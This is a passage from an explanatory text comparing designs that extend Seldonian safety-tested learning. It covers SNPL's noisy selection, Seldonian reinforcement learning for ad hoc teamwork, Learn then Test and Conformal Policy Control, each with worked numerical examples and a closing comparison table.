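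The framework's creators list both problems as open in UMass' *Advanced Topics*. They suggest letting candidate selection decide how much data to take, accounting for the fact that taking too much would make the safety test's bounds too loose for anything to pass. They also ask whether a user who gets NSF could reuse the old safety data. Several other research groups have since developed designs that change the split, the single test or both.

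### Adding noise to the selection

A large technology company ran a randomized trial to learn which of two text message treatments each user should get. It wanted to keep more users without spending too much on messages. In *SNPL*, researchers at Cornell, Meta and Netflix used the results to choose among 2,949 policies. They wanted 90 percent confidence that the chosen policy would not reduce user retention or raise message costs by more than 50 percent.

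The effects were small compared with the noise in the data. For some policies, the gap between the estimated outcome and its limit was less than 1 percent of the estimate's standard error. With this much noise, a policy that looks safe on one half of the data often looks unsafe on the other. Testing all 2,949 policies on all the data would have required dividing the permitted 10 percent error among 5,898 bounds.

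The researchers instead limited how much the choice of policy could depend on any one user's record. A randomized selection procedure is stable if replacing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a small factor. With their settings and 12,000 users, this factor is about 1.0009. The definition comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish results from a data set without revealing whether a particular person is in it.

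The proof for job applicants relied on independence between the candidate and the safety data, but stability can take the place of independence. If the company selects a policy with one group of 12,000 users and tests it on a second group, the probability of a mistake stays within the test's limit. If the company then replaces the first group with the second, one user at a time, it ends up selecting and testing with the same people. Each replacement multiplies the probability of a mistake by at most 1.0009.

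If all 12,000 replacements pushed in the same direction, the total factor could be about 57,000, and the guarantee would be worthless. But the users are independent of one another, so most of the changes cancel out. Apart from a small extra probability s, the total factor is at most

exp(γ²/2 + γ√(ln(2/s)/2)),

where γ (gamma) sets how strongly the selection may depend on the data. The researchers used γ = 0.1. With s = 0.15 percent, the factor is about 1.21. If the test's own error rate is at most 8.1 percent, the total is about 8.1 × 1.21 + 0.15, or 10 percent. Using the same data twice therefore costs less than two percentage points of the permitted error.

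The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a random threshold centered on zero.
2. Take the policies one at a time. For each one, calculate lower bounds on how far retention and cost are inside their limits, take the smaller bound and add fresh random noise.
3. Put the policy on a shortlist if the result is above the threshold, and stop once the shortlist has ten policies.
4. Recalculate the bounds for the shortlisted policies without noise, using the stricter 8.1 percent level, and remove every policy with a bound at or below zero.
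5. Return the remaining policy with the highest estimated retention, or the baseline policy if none remains.

The noise makes the shortlist stable. The final bounds have to hold for only ten policies, so they need about half as much data as bounds for all 2,949 would.

The researchers compared this algorithm with a test of every policy and with three versions that split the data, using 300 simulated samples for each sample size. With 12,000 users and strict bounds, their algorithm returned a new policy in 99.3 percent of simulations, while none of the alternatives did so in more than 34 percent. Its average gain in retention was 150 percent higher than the best alternative's. None of the policies it returned broke a limit, but the researchers had to estimate the policies' true effects, and they drew their samples from the same 13,000 or so users.

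The noisy selection probably did not cause this success. According to the published formulas, the noise added to each policy's bound has an average size of at least 29 with 12,000 users. Both outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can change either of them by more than 1. If the experiments used this much noise, the shortlist was nearly a random draw. The researchers note that a test of every policy can choose from the full list "rather than a random subset".

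A random shortlist can still work if many of the policies are safe. The company had used most of its 1.2 million records to build the list, and had chosen policies with good trade-offs between cost and retention. From such a list, a user could draw ten policies at random, leave out the noise and divide the full 10 percent among their bounds.

The alternatives did better when the effects were easier to detect. In an artificial example with 2,500 policies, the researchers' algorithm returned a new policy in 20 percent of simulations, compared with 54 percent for testing every policy and 51 percent for splitting the data and using a quarter of it for selection. The split versions lacked the doubled allowance that helps Seldonian candidates pass, so a more careful search might have narrowed the gap in the text message experiment.

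### Testing a list of policies for working with unfamiliar partners

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to cooperate without agreeing on a plan first. Its example is a warehouse robot that shares the floor with robots from other manufacturers. The robot can move faster if the others are cautious, but should slow down to avoid crashes if they are reckless.

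The user supplies records of the robot working with its partners, a list of candidate policies and a list of ways the partners might behave. The user also supplies measures of desirable behavior, such as how often the robot avoids a collision. These measures are positive when the behavior is acceptable, the reverse of g. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the records into a training part and a testing part.
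2. Use the training part to estimate how the warehouse responds to the robots' actions, and to find which of the listed behaviors best fits each partner.
3. Use the testing part to calculate a lower bound on each measure for each candidate, dividing δ among the candidates.
4. Keep the candidates whose bounds are all above zero.
5. Return the one with the highest estimated reward, or "No Solution" if none remains.

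Zorzi and colleagues' method is close to the insulin algorithm, which also tested every candidate on a list. They split the data, but they use the training part to build a model that makes importance sampling estimates vary less, rather than to choose a candidate.

Suppose a record has an importance weight of 10, the robot's coordination score in it was 0.85, and the model predicted 0.8. Ordinary importance sampling would count it as 10 × 0.85 = 8.5. The doubly robust method starts from the prediction and applies the weight only to the model's error, which gives 0.8 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.3. If the model is wrong, the estimates vary more, but they are still right on average as long as the user knows how the old policy chose its actions. A wrong guess about a partner's behavior therefore makes it harder to approve a policy but doesn't by itself invalidate the guarantee.

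The researchers tested the method on three games with four candidate policies in each. In Chain World, three players move forward only if they all choose the same action. The constraint required enough agreement between them, while the reward came mostly from reaching the end. An algorithm that chose the policy with the highest estimated reward picked an unacceptable one in 10 to 25 percent of runs, while the new method never did. With Student's t-test and only 20 recorded games, the new method returned a policy about a quarter of the time.

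Larger games required much more data. In a two-player version of blackjack, the method began returning policies at around 5,000 recorded games, and with 10,000 every policy it returned was acceptable. Without the model, it never returned a policy. The t-test version returned a few bad policies when there was very little data. In a food-gathering game with more than 31,000 combinations of situation and action, the t-test version returned a policy about 75 percent of the time with 10,000 records.

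In both larger games, the researchers also limited the estimates to a plausible range to make them less variable. This raises very low estimates, which can make a policy look better than it is, and the formal guarantee doesn't account for that.

The partners may be unfamiliar, but the method assumes that they choose their actions independently of the robot's policy and keep behaving as they did in the records. In the experiments, the partners' policies never changed. If the warehouse replaced its cautious robots with reckless ones, the guarantee would no longer apply, even if "reckless" was on the user's list. Zorzi and colleagues also acknowledge that users may not have a good list of candidates. They tried unsuccessfully to replace the most computationally demanding calculation with neural networks and other approximations.

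### Testing candidates in order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for testing a list of candidates. The user starts with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the confidence score required to label an image as containing a dog. The user lists the settings to consider and chooses a limit α on the model's risk, such as 10 percent for the average share of wrong labels. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α. It returns every setting for which it rejects this hypothesis, and the chance that any returned setting has a risk above α is at most δ.

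This guarantee has the same form as a Seldonian one, with g equal to the risk minus α. The user may choose any setting that passes, and if none passes, the method returns no setting.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to test several settings without dividing δ among them. Suppose the employer uses D1 to fit ten lines, each with a different penalty for unfairness, and lists them from the heaviest penalty to the lightest. The employer tests the first line on D2 at the full 5 percent level. If it passes, the employer tests the second at the same level, and so on until a line fails.

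The total chance of a mistake is still at most 5 percent. Suppose the seventh line is the first unfair one on the list. The employer can't approve any unfair line without first approving the seventh, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. The order must not depend on D2. It also affects how well the method works, because if the first line fails, the employer gets nothing, even if the second would have passed.

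*Learn then Test* appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025, and researchers still use it as a baseline. In an experiment on medical questions by Prinster and colleagues, it was one of the methods that kept fewer true claims. They attribute this to the extra caution that a high-probability guarantee requires.

### Adjusting a policy

The methods so far accept or reject each policy as it stands. Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, can instead use a new policy part of the way, by capping the ratio between its probability of an action and the trusted baseline's. If the cap is β (beta), the adjusted policy's probability for each action is proportional to

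min(new probability, β × baseline probability).

Take the two advertisements from the earlier example. The old policy shows A to 80 percent of visitors and B to 20 percent, while the new one reverses these shares. Suppose that A leads to complaints from 1 percent of the people who see it and B from 10 percent, and that the company will accept complaints from at most 6 percent of visitors:

| Cap β | Share shown B | Complaints |
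|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (old policy) | 20% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 7.0% |
| 4 (new policy) | 80% | 8.2% |

If the new policy were the only candidate, a safety test with enough data would reject it, and the company would continue to show B to 20 percent of visitors. With a cap of 1.25, it could show B to 56 percent. It could do this without retraining anything, by drawing an advertisement from the old policy, always keeping it if it is B, keeping it only 20 percent of the time if it is A, and drawing again whenever it discards one.

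In practice, the company doesn't know the complaint rates, so it has to choose β from its records. The algorithm tries caps from the smallest to the largest. For each one, it uses importance weights to estimate the average loss under the adjusted policy, including one imaginary record with the worst possible loss in the average. It stops when this average exceeds α and uses the previous cap. If the average exceeds α even for the smallest cap, it uses the baseline.

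This check is less demanding than a high-probability test. Suppose there are 99 equally weighted records and α is 6 percent. With the imaginary record included, up to five of the 99 visitors may have complained, because (5 + 1)/100 is 6 percent. A test with 95 percent confidence would allow only one complaint. A policy with a true complaint rate of 8 percent would pass the first check about 19 percent of the time. A Seldonian algorithm with δ at 5 percent can't approve such a policy that often, but a limit on the average can allow it if the policies in the other runs are safer.

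Neither kind of guarantee implies the other at the same limit. The average risk can be low even if a few data sets lead to very harmful policies. Conversely, suppose a Seldonian algorithm limits the risk to 5 percent with δ = 5 percent. In the worst case, 95 percent of data sets lead to a risk of 5 percent and the rest to a risk of 100 percent, for an average of 9.75 percent.

The theorem for Conformal Policy Control also has an extra term that depends on stability. It states that the expected loss is at most

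α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε here measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record changes. With α at 20 percent, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 24 percent. The exact importance weights also take too long to compute when the data come from several rounds of policies, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

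In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became infeasible. With it, the researchers could keep the infeasible share near their chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60 percent led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such high limits make sense when a failure only wastes an attempt, but not when it could hurt someone.

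A Seldonian algorithm can also adjust a policy before testing it. Candidate selection could use D1 to choose β, much as the first advertising algorithm limited how far a candidate could move from the old policy. Or the company could list several caps from smallest to largest and test them in order with Learn then Test. Either approach would produce a partly adjusted policy with a high-probability guarantee, but would usually need more data or a smaller cap.

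### Whether Seldonian guarantees are "conditional"

Prinster and colleagues call their own guarantee "marginal" because it averages over both the calibration data and the situations in which the agent acts, and they call Seldonian guarantees "conditional". They write that a marginal guarantee is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation, and they cite the 2019 *Science* article for stronger conditional guarantees. A reader might conclude that a Seldonian algorithm protects each patient or applicant.

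The formal definition doesn't support that conclusion. In Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, only the data set D is random, as Thomas and colleagues state, and g is usually an average over a whole population. Even the insulin guarantee, which covered a single patient, was about an average over many days.

The guarantee isn't conditional on the algorithm returning a solution either, since δ limits the failure rate over all runs, including those that end in NSF. "Conditional" is accurate only in a narrower sense. g(a(D)) is the risk of the solution produced from a particular data set D, and that risk has to be acceptable for at least 95 percent of data sets. Conformal Policy Control limits only the average risk over data sets.

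### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Splits the data? | Candidates tested | Guarantee | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual design, Thomas and colleagues | Yes, to choose and then test | One | High probability | NSF |
| *SNPL* | Not after the list is ready | Shortlist of up to ten, from 2,949 | High probability | Baseline |
| Teamwork, Zorzi and colleagues | Yes, to build a model | A given list, four in the experiments | High probability | "No Solution" |
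| Learn then Test, Angelopoulos and colleagues | Yes, to train the model | A given list | High probability | No setting |
| Conformal Policy Control, Prinster and colleagues | Yes, to train the new policy | A range of caps | Average loss, plus a stability term | Baseline |

These designs often move the split instead of removing it. If the list of candidates comes from data, those data can't also serve as ordinary test data. The technology company kept only about 1 percent of its records for choosing and testing a policy, because it had used most of the others to build the list.

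A list works well when the user has few records and few promising candidates. Conformal Policy Control suits a user who has a safe baseline, can calculate how likely each policy is to take each action, and cares mainly about the average harm over many uses.

The original design is still the better choice when nobody can list the candidates in advance, as with a language model that has billions of weights. Its guarantee also holds no matter how the developer made the candidate, while the guarantee in *SNPL* depends on adding the right amount of noise during selection. A programming error in that step could invalidate the *SNPL* guarantee.

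The original design also makes it easier for an outsider to check a solution. A hospital could keep D2 to itself, let a company train a dosing rule however it likes, and run the safety test on the finished rule. The hospital would have to trust its own records and test, but not the company's training process.
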